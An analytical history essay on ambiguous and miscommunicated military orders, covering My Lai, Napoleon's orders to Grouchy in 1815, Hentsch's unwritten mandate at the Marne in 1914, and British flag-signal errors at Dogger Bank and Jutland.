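Paul Meadlo, a private in Calley's platoon, did misread an order that morning. He and Dennis Conti were guarding a group of villagers beside the trail when Calley, as Conti remembered it, told them to "take care of" the people. The two men kept guarding them. Calley came back ten or fifteen minutes later and asked why the villagers weren't dead. Meadlo said he hadn't known they were supposed to kill them. Calley said he wanted them dead, and he and Meadlo opened fire.

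Calley's first order was ambiguous, and the villagers stayed alive while Meadlo misunderstood it. Meadlo understood the second order perfectly, but it was unlawful and he should have refused it, as Dursi did at the ditch. Checking that a subordinate has understood an order does not protect against an unlawful one, and here the check led directly to the killing.

Bergthold, by contrast, understood Medina correctly. He heard that the company was to destroy the enemy and that only the enemy would be there. He said Medina had not told the company to kill everyone. But nobody told him what to do if they found other people there, and he and others took the silence as permission.

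A commander can prevent that inference by giving instructions for the people he does not expect to meet. Barker could have told his captains to fire only at people who were armed or attacking, and to send everyone else under guard to a named place. He had less excuse than most for leaving this out, because he had already considered that the villagers might be at home.

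## Directing a force out of sight: Napoleon's orders to Grouchy, 1815

In June 1815 Napoleon warned Marshal Emmanuel de Grouchy in writing that the Prussian army might be trying to join the British. Like Barker at My Lai, he foresaw a danger but did not say how to respond to it. The next day Grouchy and his 33,000 men were fighting at Wavre, about ten miles from Waterloo, while most of the Prussians marched to help defeat Napoleon.

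Napoleon had invaded Belgium on 15 June, hoping to beat two armies before they could combine. The Duke of Wellington commanded British, Dutch, Belgian and German troops, and Marshal Blücher the Prussians. On 16 June Napoleon beat Blücher at Ligny. Both allied armies then retreated north, Wellington to a ridge near Waterloo and Blücher to Wavre, on the river Dyle. Napoleon assumed that the Prussians had gone east towards Namur, and Project Hougoumont points out that he sent no cavalry patrols towards Wavre until very late.

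Five messages between Grouchy and either Napoleon or his chief of staff, Marshal Soult, bear on what Grouchy did. Historians disagree about when the last two arrived.

| Message | Written | Arrived | What the words allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Napoleon to Grouchy, spoken | 17 June, around noon | At once | Following the Prussians wherever they had gone |
| Napoleon to Grouchy, dictated to General Bertrand | 17 June, about 1 p.m. | Soon afterwards | Going to Gembloux, then whatever Grouchy thought best |
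| Grouchy to Napoleon | 17 June, 10 p.m. | 18 June, about 2 a.m. | A report, in which Grouchy proposed to follow the Prussians to Wavre or Perwez |
| Soult to Grouchy | 18 June, 10 a.m. | 1 p.m. or 4 p.m. | Going to Wavre in order to get closer to Napoleon |
| Soult to Grouchy | 18 June, 1 p.m. | 5 p.m., or between 6 and 7 | Joining Napoleon's right flank immediately |

### Two orders on 17 June

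Grouchy is the main source for the spoken order. By his account, Napoleon told him to pursue the Prussians and not to lose sight of them. Napoleon added that he would fight the English himself if they stood south of the Forest of Soignes, the woods between Waterloo and Brussels.

Soon afterwards a cavalry general reported that he had seen some 20,000 Prussians at Gembloux, which was not on the way to Namur. Soult was absent, so Napoleon dictated a new order to General Bertrand. Grouchy was to go to Gembloux, scout towards Namur and Maastricht, and pursue the enemy. He was also to find out whether the Prussians were separating from the English or meant to unite with them and fight another battle to protect Brussels or Liège.

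The American historian Ropes, in *The Campaign of Waterloo*, stresses that Napoleon gave no directions for either case, so that Grouchy was "entirely untrammelled". Ropes is right about the text, but Grouchy may have felt less free. Napoleon had just given him a narrower instruction in person and did not cancel it in the written order. The places Napoleon told him to explore also lay to the east, away from Wellington.

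Grouchy's infantry set out between two and three in the afternoon, in heavy rain, and covered less than eight miles before stopping for the night at Gembloux.

### The report that Napoleon did not answer

At ten that evening Grouchy reported that the Prussians had split into two columns, one heading for Wavre and the other apparently for Perwez, farther east. He said that if most of them were going to Wavre, he would follow them there to keep them from Brussels and "to separate them from Wellington".

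Napoleon had this report by about two in the morning. Grouchy had told the officer who carried it to wait for an answer, but Napoleon sent none. He knew by then that Wellington's army was in position in front of him, and his cavalry had learned that a strong Prussian column had gone towards Wavre, but Grouchy knew neither fact.

Ropes finds Napoleon's silence impossible to account for, but suggests one explanation. To separate the Prussians at Wavre from Wellington, Grouchy would have to cross the Dyle and get between them. Napoleon may have thought this so obvious that another order was unnecessary. But Grouchy had written of following the Prussians, which would put him behind them. If Ropes is right, both men accepted the phrase about separating the two armies but had different marches in mind.

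A letter Colonel Marbot wrote to Grouchy in 1830 gives some evidence of what Napoleon pictured. According to the letter, Napoleon sent Marbot's hussars to his right at about eleven that morning, with instructions to send patrols to the Dyle bridges at Moustier and Ottignies and look out for Grouchy. Marbot drew the letter largely from his official report, but the editors of his memoirs could not find the original of that report. If his account is accurate, Napoleon never told Grouchy which bridges he expected him to use, though he had told Marbot.

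Napoleon had time to answer Grouchy's report. It had taken about four hours to arrive, so a reply written by three in the morning would have reached Gembloux at around seven, before any of Grouchy's main column had left.

### Gérard and the sound of the guns

At daybreak on 18 June Grouchy wrote to one of his cavalry commanders that Blücher was clearly retreating towards Brussels. But he kept to the route and the late start he had chosen the evening before, when he thought the Prussians might have gone east. His cavalry left at half past seven, General Vandamme's corps at eight and General Gérard's at nine.

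Late in the morning Grouchy stopped for breakfast at a notary's house in Walhain. In a dispatch to Napoleon timed at eleven, he wrote that three Prussian corps were marching towards Brussels. He expected to be at Wavre that evening, between the Prussians and Wellington, "whom I presume to be in retreat". He had barely handed the dispatch to an officer when he heard the guns of Waterloo.

Gérard urged Grouchy to march towards the sound of the guns. One general doubted that the artillery could cross the country, and another offered to clear the way. Grouchy replied that his instructions obliged him not to lose sight of the Prussians. According to Adventures in Historyland's *Grouchy the Invincible* (2015), Gérard then asked to go with his corps alone, and Grouchy refused to split his force across the Dyle. Grouchy's son later wrote that his father did not think the advice itself was bad, but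 objected to Gérard's haughty way of giving it.

Grouchy's refusal to split his force was sound, because the order Napoleon dictated to Bertrand had told him to keep his two infantry corps within a league of each other. His refusal to march the whole force toward the guns is harder to defend. He had just written that Wellington was probably retreating, but the gunfire was more recent evidence than any letter, and it showed that Wellington had stopped to fight.

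Gunfire is still a poor substitute for an order. Grouchy could not tell from it whether Napoleon was winning or wanted help. People also judge its distance badly. O'Keeffe's *Waterloo: The Aftermath* describes crowds in Brussels listening to the fighting on 16 June and guessing that it was six, ten or twenty miles away. The same day, General d'Erlon's corps of 21,000 men marched from Marshal Ney's battle towards Napoleon's, turned back when Ney recalled it, and did almost nothing in either.

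But Grouchy had more to go on than the sound of the guns. He knew that three Prussian corps were ahead of him, and Napoleon had told him that there might be a battle south of the forest. The British general Edward Hamley defended him by arguing that he expected the Prussians to join Wellington at Brussels, in which case a French force at Wavre would threaten their supply line. This explains the march better than anything Grouchy wrote at the time, but the plan depended on Wellington going to Brussels, and the guns showed that he hadn't. Adventures in Historyland relates that when Grouchy then heard that the Prussians had crossed the bridges at Wavre to get closer to the British, he took it as proof that they were retreating north.

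### "On Wavre, in order to approach us"

In the order of 10 a.m., Soult told Grouchy about the Prussian column the cavalry had discovered and said that Napoleon was about to attack the English at Waterloo. Napoleon wanted Grouchy to direct his movements "on Wavre, in order to approach us", and to stay in communication. Grouchy was to reach Wavre as soon as possible, pushing ahead of him any Prussians who had gone that way.

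The two parts of the instruction were consistent on Soult's map, because Wavre was closer to Napoleon than Gembloux, where Grouchy had last reported from. They conflicted only if the Prussians defended Wavre, because Grouchy would then have to fight for the town and would get no closer to Napoleon.

Ropes holds that the order's purpose should have prevailed. He compares Grouchy to a servant whose master, on a walking tour, tells him to take the luggage to a certain town so that the master can easily get at it. The servant learns that a downed railway bridge has cut the town off from his master, and takes the luggage there anyway. The comparison fits the words "in order to approach us", but it leaves out the Prussians. Soult wanted Grouchy to push them ahead of him, which Grouchy could hardly do while placing himself between them and Napoleon.

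How much the wording mattered depends on when the order arrived. Ropes puts this at four o'clock, when Grouchy was already fighting at Wavre. In that case it did not affect his route, and historians who say he was obeying an order to go to Wavre are wrong, because he had not yet received it. Adventures in Historyland has a courier overtake him at about one, an hour before the head of his column reached the side roads to the bridges. If so, the order arrived in time to turn him towards Napoleon, but the only destination Soult named was Wavre, where Grouchy was already heading.

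### Whether the battle was joined or won

By one o'clock the battle had started, and Soult wrote again. He approved a march to "Corbaix or to Wavre" but told Grouchy always to manoeuvre towards the main army and to join its right. Then the French intercepted a letter showing that General Bülow's Prussian corps was coming to attack that flank, and they thought they could see his troops on the heights of St Lambert. Soult added a postscript telling Grouchy to "lose not an instant" in joining the main army and crushing Bülow.

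This order was finally clear, but Napoleon was already fighting Bülow when Grouchy received it. O'Keeffe says it arrived at five, and Ropes says between six and seven.

Soult had written that the battle was "engagée" (joined), but Grouchy insisted for the rest of his life that he had read "gagnée" (won). He said that the handwriting was very hard to make out, and that his chief of staff and his senior aide had read the word the same way. Ropes reports that the chief of staff, General Le Sénécal, added that Grouchy had questioned the courier closely but found him too drunk to explain anything.

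The two words look so alike that the mistake is quite possible. But the evidence that it happened comes from Grouchy and his staff, and the rest of the letter doesn't read like news of a victory. Soult described where the enemy's centre was and begged for help against a fresh Prussian corps. Perhaps this mismatch is why Grouchy questioned the courier.

The misreading did little harm. Grouchy's cavalry took the bridge at Limale between six and seven, and he got troops across the Dyle for the night, roughly as the postscript required. O'Keeffe concludes that nothing Grouchy could have done by then would have materially affected the battle.

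### Whether Grouchy could have stopped the Prussians

Grouchy could have followed Gérard's advice and still stayed on the Wavre road as far as La Baraque, since up to there it was also a good route to the bridges. The head of the column reached La Baraque at about two o'clock. From just beyond it, side roads led to Limale, about two miles away, and to Moustier, less than three miles away. The Prussians had left the bridges standing, with only a small detachment at Limale. Ropes thinks Grouchy could have had his whole force across by four o'clock, and would then have stopped the Prussians from attacking Napoleon's flank that day.

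This is optimistic. *Waterloo campaign* gives the distance from Gembloux to Wavre as 15 miles, and Vandamme's men took from eight until four to cover it, including about an hour of skirmishing. At that pace, roughly two miles an hour, the leading troops would have crossed at Moustier at half past three, with Gérard's corps about an hour behind. Grouchy described the country between him and Napoleon's right as six miles of woods and ravines, which would have taken another three hours to cross.

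Grouchy would probably have been too late to stop Bülow's corps. At four o'clock, two of its brigades were already resting in a wood west of Lasne, close to Napoleon's flank, and the other two were not far behind. Ropes rightly says that Grouchy needed only to threaten the Prussians' road, not to reach Napoleon, and he might well have held up General Pirch's corps, which had not yet reached St Lambert. But General Zieten's corps was on a more northerly road, and it reached Wellington's left at about half past seven, just as the French attack was failing. Ropes supposes that Zieten would have halted if he had heard that Grouchy was fighting the other corps, and he might have, but Wellington badly needed his help.

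An earlier start would have helped Napoleon much more. Jomini thought Grouchy could have left at daybreak and reached Moustier by ten. At eleven only Bülow's advance guard was at St Lambert, and the other three Prussian corps were still in and around Wavre. Ropes suspects Blücher's chief of staff, Gneisenau, was holding them back because he doubted Wellington would fight.

The French historian Charras objected that Prussian cavalry would have spotted the march, and that Grouchy would have found 40,000 men and 150 guns waiting behind the Dyle. Ropes doubts that the Prussians could have moved so many so quickly, since they believed that only 12,000 to 15,000 men were following them. Even if Charras was right, those 40,000 men could not have been marching to Waterloo at the same time, so Grouchy could have greatly helped Napoleon even if he failed to cross the river.

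### Blame and altered documents

Napoleon and his followers in exile on St Helena were the first to make the accusations against Grouchy, according to Selin's *Marshal Grouchy in America*. Selin's *What did Napoleon say about the Battle of Waterloo?* records that Napoleon told a British admiral that Grouchy's failure to check the Prussians was one of two causes of his defeat.

Grouchy's worst mistakes came before anyone heard a gun. He knew at daybreak that speed mattered, but he did not hurry. He sent one staff officer with a small escort to look at the Moustier bridge, and otherwise did not scout to his left until he reached Wavre. There his infantry spent the afternoon attacking strongly defended bridges in and near the town, although he could have gone round by Limale.

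Napoleon had erred even earlier, when he sent away nearly a third of his army after he had begun to suspect that the Prussians might join Wellington. Weapons and Warfare's *The Battle of Waterloo by William Sadler* argues that he should have concentrated on beating Wellington. Soult apparently agreed. Baudus, who served on Soult's staff, recalled him calling it a great fault to detach so many men. But Soult drafted both orders of 18 June and did not name a bridge in either. Ropes thinks Napoleon probably never checked the ten o'clock order.

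For decades historians judged Napoleon and Grouchy without the written order that Napoleon sent Grouchy on 17 June. In pamphlets published in Philadelphia, Grouchy denied that he had received any written order that day. He had an obvious motive, because the order proved that Napoleon had warned him of the danger and had left him free to deal with it. Soult had been away when Napoleon dictated the order to Bertrand, so Soult's papers contained no copy, and Grouchy used its absence to support his denial. The order did not appear in print until 1842. Clausewitz, who wrote before then, believed Grouchy and concluded that Napoleon had given him only a general instruction to pursue.

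Ropes also found changes in the texts printed in Grouchy's memoirs. Grouchy had altered his own report of 10 p.m. In the memoirs' version of the 1 p.m. order, "Corbaix or to Wavre" has become "Corbaix and to Wavre", which makes it look as though Napoleon had approved the whole march. Ropes knew of no other work that printed the "and". The memoirs' version of the order also includes a sentence in which Soult declines to tell Grouchy which direction to take.

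Napoleon's account is unreliable too. On St Helena, without his papers, he described orders he said he had sent to Grouchy on the night before Waterloo. Ropes believes that Napoleon never sent them, and that he misremembered what he had expected Grouchy to do as what he had ordered. Napoleon had also forgotten the order he dictated to Bertrand, which was the best evidence in his favour.

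## Sending an officer to speak for the commander: Hentsch at the Marne, 1914

On 8 September 1914 the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch to visit five armies. Moltke gave him nothing in writing, whereas Napoleon had followed up his spoken order to Grouchy with a written one. The next day Hentsch, acting in the name of supreme headquarters, ordered one of those armies to retreat. He believed the decision was his to make, unlike Nolan at Balaklava, who carried an order but had no power to decide anything.

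Moltke was the nephew of the Prussian Moltke who had told commanders to issue only the most essential orders. His armies had marched through Belgium into France in August, and by early September those on the right wing were close to Paris. Then the French and British turned and attacked from Paris to Verdun, in the Battle of the Marne. General Alexander von Kluck's First Army, at the outer end of the German line, swung round to fight a new French army on the river Ourcq. This opened a gap of about 50 kilometres between Kluck's army and General Karl von Bülow's Second Army. Little more than cavalry held the gap, and the British were slowly marching into it.

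Moltke's headquarters was in a small school building in Luxembourg, more than 150 miles from the First Army. It had telephone lines to the Fourth and Fifth Armies but none to the First. *The Hentsch Inquiry* (2024), a reprint of a 1922 article by the British general Edmonds, is therefore too sweeping when it says that headquarters could reach the armies only by officers in cars and by radio, which took eight to twelve hours. By the morning of 8 September, Moltke had heard nothing from Kluck or Bülow for two days.

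### The instructions nobody wrote down

Moltke had sent officers to speak for him before. According to HistoryNet, he had said in peacetime that an officer from headquarters could simply tell the commanding generals what Moltke intended. *Timeline*, a chronology of the campaign, shows mixed results in August. On 17 August, Lieutenant Colonel Wilhelm von Dommes asked the Sixth Army to keep falling back before the French, and left believing that it would. But its commander, Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, had told Dommes that headquarters should either leave him free to act or direct him step by step, and he ordered an attack the same day.

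Dommes had no power to give orders. But Edmonds writes that in the war of 1870–71, liaison officers from headquarters could explain orders and, if necessary, issue them. Hentsch had already done something similar on 5 September, when he brought the First Army an order to turn and face Paris and told Kluck's chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, that there was no need to hurry. Kuhl took this as permission to keep going south.

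Three days later Hentsch discussed his new mission with Moltke, Dommes and the chief of operations, Gerhard Tappen. Then he apparently spoke to Moltke alone. Nobody took notes of that conversation, and accounts of his instructions differ.

| Account | What Hentsch was to do | Whether he could order a retreat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hentsch's report, 15 September 1914 | Order the armies back to a named line "in case of necessity" | Yes, if he found it necessary |
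| Captain König, who travelled with him | Act with full powers, as Hentsch told him on the drive | Yes |
| Tappen, after the war | Coordinate the armies if a retreat had begun | No |
| The inquiry of 1917 | Report on the situation and, if the right wing was already moving back, direct it so as to close the gap | Only after rearward movements had begun |

Holger Herwig's *The Marne, 1914* (2020) calls Hentsch's report the only document from the time. Hentsch wrote it after the retreat, when he had a strong reason to describe his powers broadly. But König remembered hearing the same description of those powers on the drive out, before there was a retreat to excuse. Tappen is a less reliable witness than he seems, because Major Bauer heard about the full powers from Tappen himself that morning. Tappen and Dommes also denied that the private talk with Moltke took place, and both helped choose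 the documents for the German official history.

Herwig concludes that Moltke most likely allowed Hentsch to start a withdrawal if the First Army's position made it necessary. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4*, an essay on German mission command, treats the question as open. Herwig's reading fits the evidence better, but even if he is right, Moltke didn't say what would make a retreat necessary. Hentsch told König that he wished he had written orders and that he expected to become the scapegoat.

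### The drive to Bülow

Hentsch left Luxembourg at ten in the morning with König and another captain, Koeppen. (Herwig gives times in Greenwich Mean Time, an hour behind German clocks.) He could have gone straight to the two armies that worried Moltke, but he decided to visit all five. He reached the Fifth Army at one o'clock and the Fourth at 3:15. Both planned to attack the next day, and he telephoned Luxembourg to say there was no urgency. At 5:45, as he was leaving the Third Army, he radioed that its situation was "entirely favorable", although the French had stopped its attack and Bülow had repeatedly asked it for help.

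Hentsch arrived at Bülow's headquarters, the château of Montmort, at 6:45. The shafts of the staff's wagons all pointed north, as if Bülow was preparing to leave. A junior officer had arranged them that way by accident, but the sight alarmed Hentsch.

Bülow told Hentsch the Second Army was too worn down to strike a decisive blow, and blamed Kluck for the gap. Either Bülow or his operations officer, Matthes, described the army as *Schlacke* (cinders). Hentsch said the First Army was in danger of encirclement and had to pull back from the Ourcq, and that he had full power to order this. Neither man had recent news from Kluck. Hentsch had last visited him three days earlier, before the fighting on the Ourcq had properly started.

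At first Bülow resisted, pointing out that the enemy had not yet broken through the gap. He wanted Kluck to close it by moving towards him. Hentsch answered that Kluck could no longer do this in the middle of a battle. News then came by telephone that the French had broken into Bülow's own line near Montmirail, and he pulled back part of his right wing. Everyone present agreed that the last moment for a general retreat would come when large enemy forces crossed the Marne. Hentsch reported to Luxembourg that the Second Army's situation was "serious, but not desperate", and stayed the night.

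Early the next morning, while Bülow slept, Hentsch spoke again with Matthes and with Otto von Lauenstein, Bülow's chief of staff. They decided that the Second Army could stay only if Kluck broke off his battle and closed up. If Kluck refused, Lauenstein was ready to order a retreat behind the Marne. Hentsch set off at six to see Kluck.

Bülow did not wait for the answer. A pilot reported five enemy columns marching north towards the Marne, and at 9:02 Bülow informed the neighbouring armies that he was retreating. Shortly afterwards he heard that the First Army was drawing back its left wing, and he assumed that Hentsch had ordered it, although Hentsch was still on his way to that army's headquarters.

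### The order to Kluck's army

The drive took five and a half hours. Hentsch met wounded men and supply columns fleeing the front, and frightened German reservists shot at his car. Everywhere people told him the enemy was across the Marne. He reached the First Army's headquarters at Mareuil at 11:30, and Kuhl met him in the road.

Kuhl was much more confident than Hentsch expected. Two fresh corps had steadied the line, and his right wing was about to turn the French flank. He thought the British were too slow to be a serious danger. Hentsch replied that the enemy had thrown back Bülow's right wing and reduced his army to cinders. When Kuhl objected to a retreat, Hentsch invoked his full powers and ordered one, drawing the lines of march on Kuhl's map in charcoal. Kluck was two or three hundred metres away, but neither officer sent for him. Kuhl told him afterwards, and Kluck issued the order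 at 1:15.

One officer had described a tired army as "cinders", and at Mareuil that word became the main evidence that even a victory on the Ourcq would not save Kluck's left wing. The Second Army lost 10,607 men in the first ten days of September. The Third Army lost more, 14,987, yet its staff had given Hentsch a favourable report.

Hentsch's own account of the meeting assigns him less responsibility. He wrote that Kuhl greeted him by saying that the First Army couldn't stay if the Second was going back. According to Hentsch, Kuhl had already ordered the First Army's left wing to withdraw, and one of the corps on its right had just reported that it couldn't attack. In the First Army's war diary, Kluck's staff instead recorded Hentsch as saying that Bülow's retreat was irrevocable, and that the First Army must go back whatever further news arrived. Hentsch maintained that they wrote this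 entry a day late.

Both accounts can be largely true. Kuhl probably knew from Bülow's message that Bülow was retreating, but he depended on Hentsch to tell him why. Bülow had likewise depended on Hentsch to tell him that headquarters thought Kluck was in danger.

Back in Luxembourg at 12:40 on 10 September, Hentsch told Moltke that the First Army was responsible for the whole retreat and had already issued orders to withdraw when he arrived. He said he had merely steered it in the right direction. Herwig calls this disingenuous, and it was disingenuous as a description of the whole army, but the left wing had been moving. Moltke was relieved, having feared much worse. He had wanted a general withdrawal the day before, but the Kaiser had refused.

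### The inquiry of 1917

Hentsch asked for an inquiry in 1914 but had to wait until 1917, by which time Moltke was dead. Erich Ludendorff, then deputy chief of staff, signed the finding on 24 May. He stated that Bülow had decided to retreat "independently", and that Hentsch could give binding orders because a rearward movement had begun. He found that Hentsch had not exceeded his authority and deserved "no personal reproach", but left historians to decide whether the retreat had been necessary. Even Kuhl, who had argued against the order at Mareuil, told the inquiry that Hentsch had kept within his powers.

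The finding is right about Mareuil, because Bülow had announced his retreat two and a half hours before Hentsch arrived there. Even the narrowest version of a mandate to direct a retreat therefore allowed Hentsch to give the order.

At Montmort on the evening of 8 September, Hentsch told Bülow that he had the authority to order Kluck back. Bülow had not yet decided to retreat. If the inquiry described Hentsch's instructions correctly, he had that authority only once a rearward movement had begun, so he was claiming a power he did not yet have. His defenders could answer that Bülow had already bent back his right wing, which was also a rearward movement. But the inquiry did not say how large a movement had to be to count.

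"Independently" is also too strong. Bülow was the senior commander and gave the order himself, which is why Herwig holds him responsible for starting the retreat. But Hentsch, representing headquarters, had told him and his staff the evening before and that morning that Kluck's army could not hold. Hentsch therefore helped to cause the retreat that gave him the authority to order Kluck's army to retreat too.

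Ludendorff wanted the finding to reach every divisional staff. According to *Peebles Profiles Episode XI*, some senior officers blamed Hentsch anyway. One rumour had it that a court-martial had ordered him shot. He died in February 1918 after a gallbladder operation.

### Whether the retreat threw away a victory

Jenö von Egan-Krieger, who had served on Bülow's staff, wrote in 1965 that if Hentsch's car had hit a tree, France would have asked for a ceasefire within two weeks. Kluck also blamed headquarters, arguing in *General von Kluck's Account of the First Battle of the Marne* that his army should have pressed on and might have won a great victory. The American general Peyton March was amazed that German commanders had obeyed "a perfectly unknown lieutenant colonel". March was wrong to call Hentsch unknown, because Kuhl had been Hentsch's superior and trusted him completely.

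Herwig agrees that the retreat was a mistake. No enemy force had made a major breakthrough, and the British were in no hurry. On 9 September one British corps halted until nightfall after sighting a German cavalry division and some baggage wagons. But Herwig criticises the German official history for describing every German unit as about to break through. Early on 10 September nearly 100,000 men of the Fifth Army, which had not retreated, attacked in the dark with bayonets, and French guns shattered them.

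Two days after the retreat, Lauenstein wrote that Germany would one day thank Bülow for it, and the historian Sewell Tyng later judged the decision sound. The French and British had 41 infantry divisions against 23 in the three German armies of the right wing. The Germans there were exhausted, and no large reinforcements reached them until 13 September. Hentsch reported that he asked Kuhl whether the First Army, if it won on 9 September, could help Bülow with its whole force the next day, and that Kuhl said it was in no state to do so. Hentsch gave this account in his own defence, but it fits Kuhl's objection that his troops were too exhausted and disorganised to retreat.

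Kluck might well have beaten the French on the Ourcq, but it is harder to see how he could then have turned round in time to rescue Bülow, let alone end the war. Tappen, who had been confident of victory throughout August, admitted afterwards that even winning on the Ourcq would not have been decisive. Hans-Hubertus Mack, a German army historian, points out in his foreword to Herwig's *Marne 1914* (2016) that blaming Moltke and Hentsch alone is one-sided, given the army's poor communications, its supply problems and the skill of the French.

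### What a written mandate would have settled

A one-sentence written order could have settled whether Hentsch could start a retreat or only direct one. It would have mattered most at Montmort. If Moltke had written that Hentsch could give orders only after an army had begun a general retreat, Hentsch could not have offered to order Kluck back. Bülow would have had to ask Moltke or retreat on his own responsibility. If Moltke had instead given Hentsch written authority to start a retreat, the same events would probably have followed, but Hentsch would not have needed an inquiry.

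A written order would have changed little at Mareuil. Herwig thinks that Kluck and Kuhl should have demanded one from Moltke or the Kaiser, which would have taken two days and let them finish their battle. The Kaiser's son, Crown Prince Wilhelm, demanded one when Hentsch ordered the Fifth Army back on 10 September, and he kept his army where it was until Moltke came the next day. But the army beside Wilhelm's was still in place, while Kluck would have spent those two days with Bülow leaving and the British coming up behind him.

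Moltke could also have gone himself. In late August, the French general Joseph Joffre had sent a colonel to explain an order to one of his army commanders, who refused to obey. According to *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4*, Joffre then drove 189 kilometres to see him, prepared to dismiss him on the spot, and the army attacked. When Moltke finally toured his own armies on 11 September, the Third and Fourth Armies assured him they could hold. Then Bülow warned him by radio of a French breakthrough in the centre, and Moltke ordered the Third, Fourth and Fifth Armies to retreat as well.

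Kuhl needed to hear what state the Second Army was in from Bülow, who was less than 60 kilometres away. He could not have learned it from any mandate. Four trainloads of Bülow's telephone troops were idle at Dormans that week, studying manuals on how to lay lines. Kuhl also had aircraft, and could have sent an officer to ask Bülow whether he meant to stop behind the Marne.

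## Signalling by flag: Dogger Bank and Jutland, 1915–1916

Hentsch could answer questions from the generals he visited, but an admiral in battle at sea gave many of his orders with coloured flags, and his captains had little time to ask what he meant. At Dogger Bank in January 1915, a British squadron read two flag signals as one, and three German battlecruisers escaped. At Jutland, sixteen months later, four of Britain's most powerful battleships steamed away from the enemy for several minutes because nobody aboard could make out an order to turn.

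### How flags gave orders

A signal book listed the orders an admiral was likely to need and gave the flags for each. *The Jutland controversy* (Yates, 1998) describes how the flagship's signal staff raised the flags part of the way, waited for the other ships to copy them, and then raised them fully. The order took effect when the flagship hauled the flags down, so that every ship could act at the same moment. Flags hauled down together counted as one signal.

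The copying worked as a read-back, but it proved only that a ship had seen the flags, not that its captain understood the order. Flags could be flying within a minute of the admiral's speaking. A wireless message took longer, because one ship had to encode it and the other had to decode it, and it could reveal the fleet's position. Wireless could carry any words the sender chose, though extra words caused a misreading at Leyte Gulf in 1944.

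Flags were hard to read at more than a mile or two, and they often flew near the funnels, where smoke hid them. Fleets therefore repeated important signals by searchlight or wireless, or relayed them through repeating ships. The official despatches in *Battle of Jutland* (His Majesty's Stationery Office) include a report from one repeating ship, the light cruiser Blanche, which steamed parallel to the fleet flagship, up to a mile away.

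### A signal to the wrong ships

Vice-Admiral Sir David Beatty commanded Britain's battlecruisers, which had guns as big as a battleship's but less armour and more speed. His flag lieutenant, Ralph Seymour, was responsible for his signals. On 16 December 1914 German battlecruisers under Franz Hipper shelled Scarborough, Whitby and Hartlepool, killing more than 120 people, and British squadrons tried to cut off their retreat.

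At about 11:30 Commodore William Goodenough, in the light cruiser Southampton, engaged some German light cruisers and destroyers, with Birmingham in support. Beatty could not see the fight from his flagship, Lion. At 11:50 he ordered a third cruiser, Nottingham, back to its look-out station, but according to the British Naval Staff, Lion addressed the signal to the whole light cruiser squadron. Nottingham passed it on, so Goodenough broke off the action and lost the Germans in the mist.

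The order was clear, but it went to ships that Beatty didn't mean to move. Goodenough might have doubted that any admiral wanted him to break off contact with an enemy, but Beatty might also have known something that Goodenough did not.

Others made mistakes that day too. Soon after noon the same German ships ran into a squadron of British battleships. Yates writes that Rear-Admiral Robert Arbuthnot refused to let his flag captain open fire without a signal from their superior. When Beatty heard of the sighting, he turned back east. The Naval Staff thought he would probably have met Hipper at about one o'clock if he had kept going west.

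### Dogger Bank

On 24 January 1915 Beatty's five battlecruisers chased Hipper's squadron across the North Sea towards Germany. Hipper had three battlecruisers and a slower armoured cruiser, Blücher, at the rear of his line.

At 9:35 Beatty ordered each ship to engage its opposite number. His captains could follow this only if they agreed on how many British ships were fighting. Indomitable had dropped out of range, which left four against four, but Tiger's officers apparently did not realise this and fired at the same ship as Lion, so nobody was firing at the second German ship, which could shoot undisturbed. At 10:47 Beatty ordered his ships to close the enemy as fast as they could while keeping all their guns bearing. Only Tiger seems to have logged this signal, and only as "close the enemy".

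A few minutes later a shell hit Lion and its electric power failed. At 10:54 a lookout reported a periscope, and Beatty turned the squadron 90 degrees to port, away from the Germans. To resume the chase, he then ordered two signals, which New Zealand's Navy Museum quotes as "Course North East" and "Attack the rear of the enemy". Lion's wireless and signal lamps were out of action, and it had only two halyards (ropes for hoisting flags) left. The staff flew the two signals side by side and hauled them down together. Under the rules, this made them one order, to attack the rear of the enemy bearing north-east.

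Blücher lay to the north-east. Rear-Admiral Archibald Moore, the second in command, took the four remaining battlecruisers to finish it off, although it was already sinking. Hipper's other ships escaped, and by the time Beatty had moved to another battlecruiser, it was too late to catch them.

Seymour could have hauled down the course signal first, let the ships obey it, and then hauled down the other. That would have removed the words "bearing north-east", but the ships might still have abandoned the chase, because Blücher had been the rear ship of the German line all morning.

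Accounts differ on how the signal book made things worse. *Battle of Dogger Bank* says that Beatty wanted Nelson's old signal "Engage the enemy more closely", found that it was no longer in the book, and used "Attack the rear of the enemy" instead. Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia, gives the substitute as "Keep nearer to the enemy" and says Moore was by then too far away to read it. The missing signal helped to cause the misreading in the first account, but in the second it only weakened a correction that came too late anyway.

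Beatty was furious, and thought it obvious that he had meant the battlecruisers. He had already ordered Indomitable, his slowest ship, to deal with Blücher, and Moore's own report mentions that order. If Moore knew of it at the time, he had reason to wonder why Beatty now wanted four ships to do the same job. Yates argues instead that the second signal was pointless, because the ships were already attacking and would have carried on without it. This overlooks the turn away from the submarine, which somebody had to reverse.

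A longer chase might have gone badly. Moore had only three ships fast enough to catch Hipper's three, and Jutland would show how easily British battlecruisers blew up. But Lion had already knocked out two of the German flagship's turrets, so the odds would have favoured Moore.

### The question about call sign DK

In late May 1916 the Admiralty expected the German fleet to leave port, and on the night of 30 May it sent the whole Grand Fleet to sea under Admiral Sir John Jellicoe. Beatty led the southern part, with six battlecruisers and, on loan, the four fast battleships of the 5th Battle Squadron under Rear-Admiral Hugh Evan-Thomas.

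The next morning Captain Thomas Jackson, the Admiralty's director of operations, went to Room 40, the codebreaking office, and asked where the direction-finding stations placed call sign DK. The staff told him Wilhelmshaven. The German commander, Reinhard Scheer, used DK in port but transferred it to a shore station whenever he sailed. In a 1928 newspaper report archived on Papers Past, a German officer explained that the flagship and the port had exchanged call signs.

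Room 40's staff knew about the transfer but did not tell Jackson. According to Naval Gazing (2022), he had once come to tell them he was glad they would no longer bother him with "this damned nonsense", which may explain why nobody volunteered more. They had answered his question correctly, and he concluded that Scheer was still in harbour. The Admiralty then told Jellicoe and Beatty that the German flagship was in the Jade, the bay at Wilhelmshaven, as of 11:10, and guessed that this was because the Germans had been unable to scout from the air.

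NSA's *Jutland Memoir* attributes the error to a misunderstanding of how the Germans used call signs. Jackson misunderstood this, but Room 40 did not. Jackson would have learned the truth if he had asked whether the German fleet had sailed, and Room 40's staff could have found out what he needed by asking why he wanted to know.

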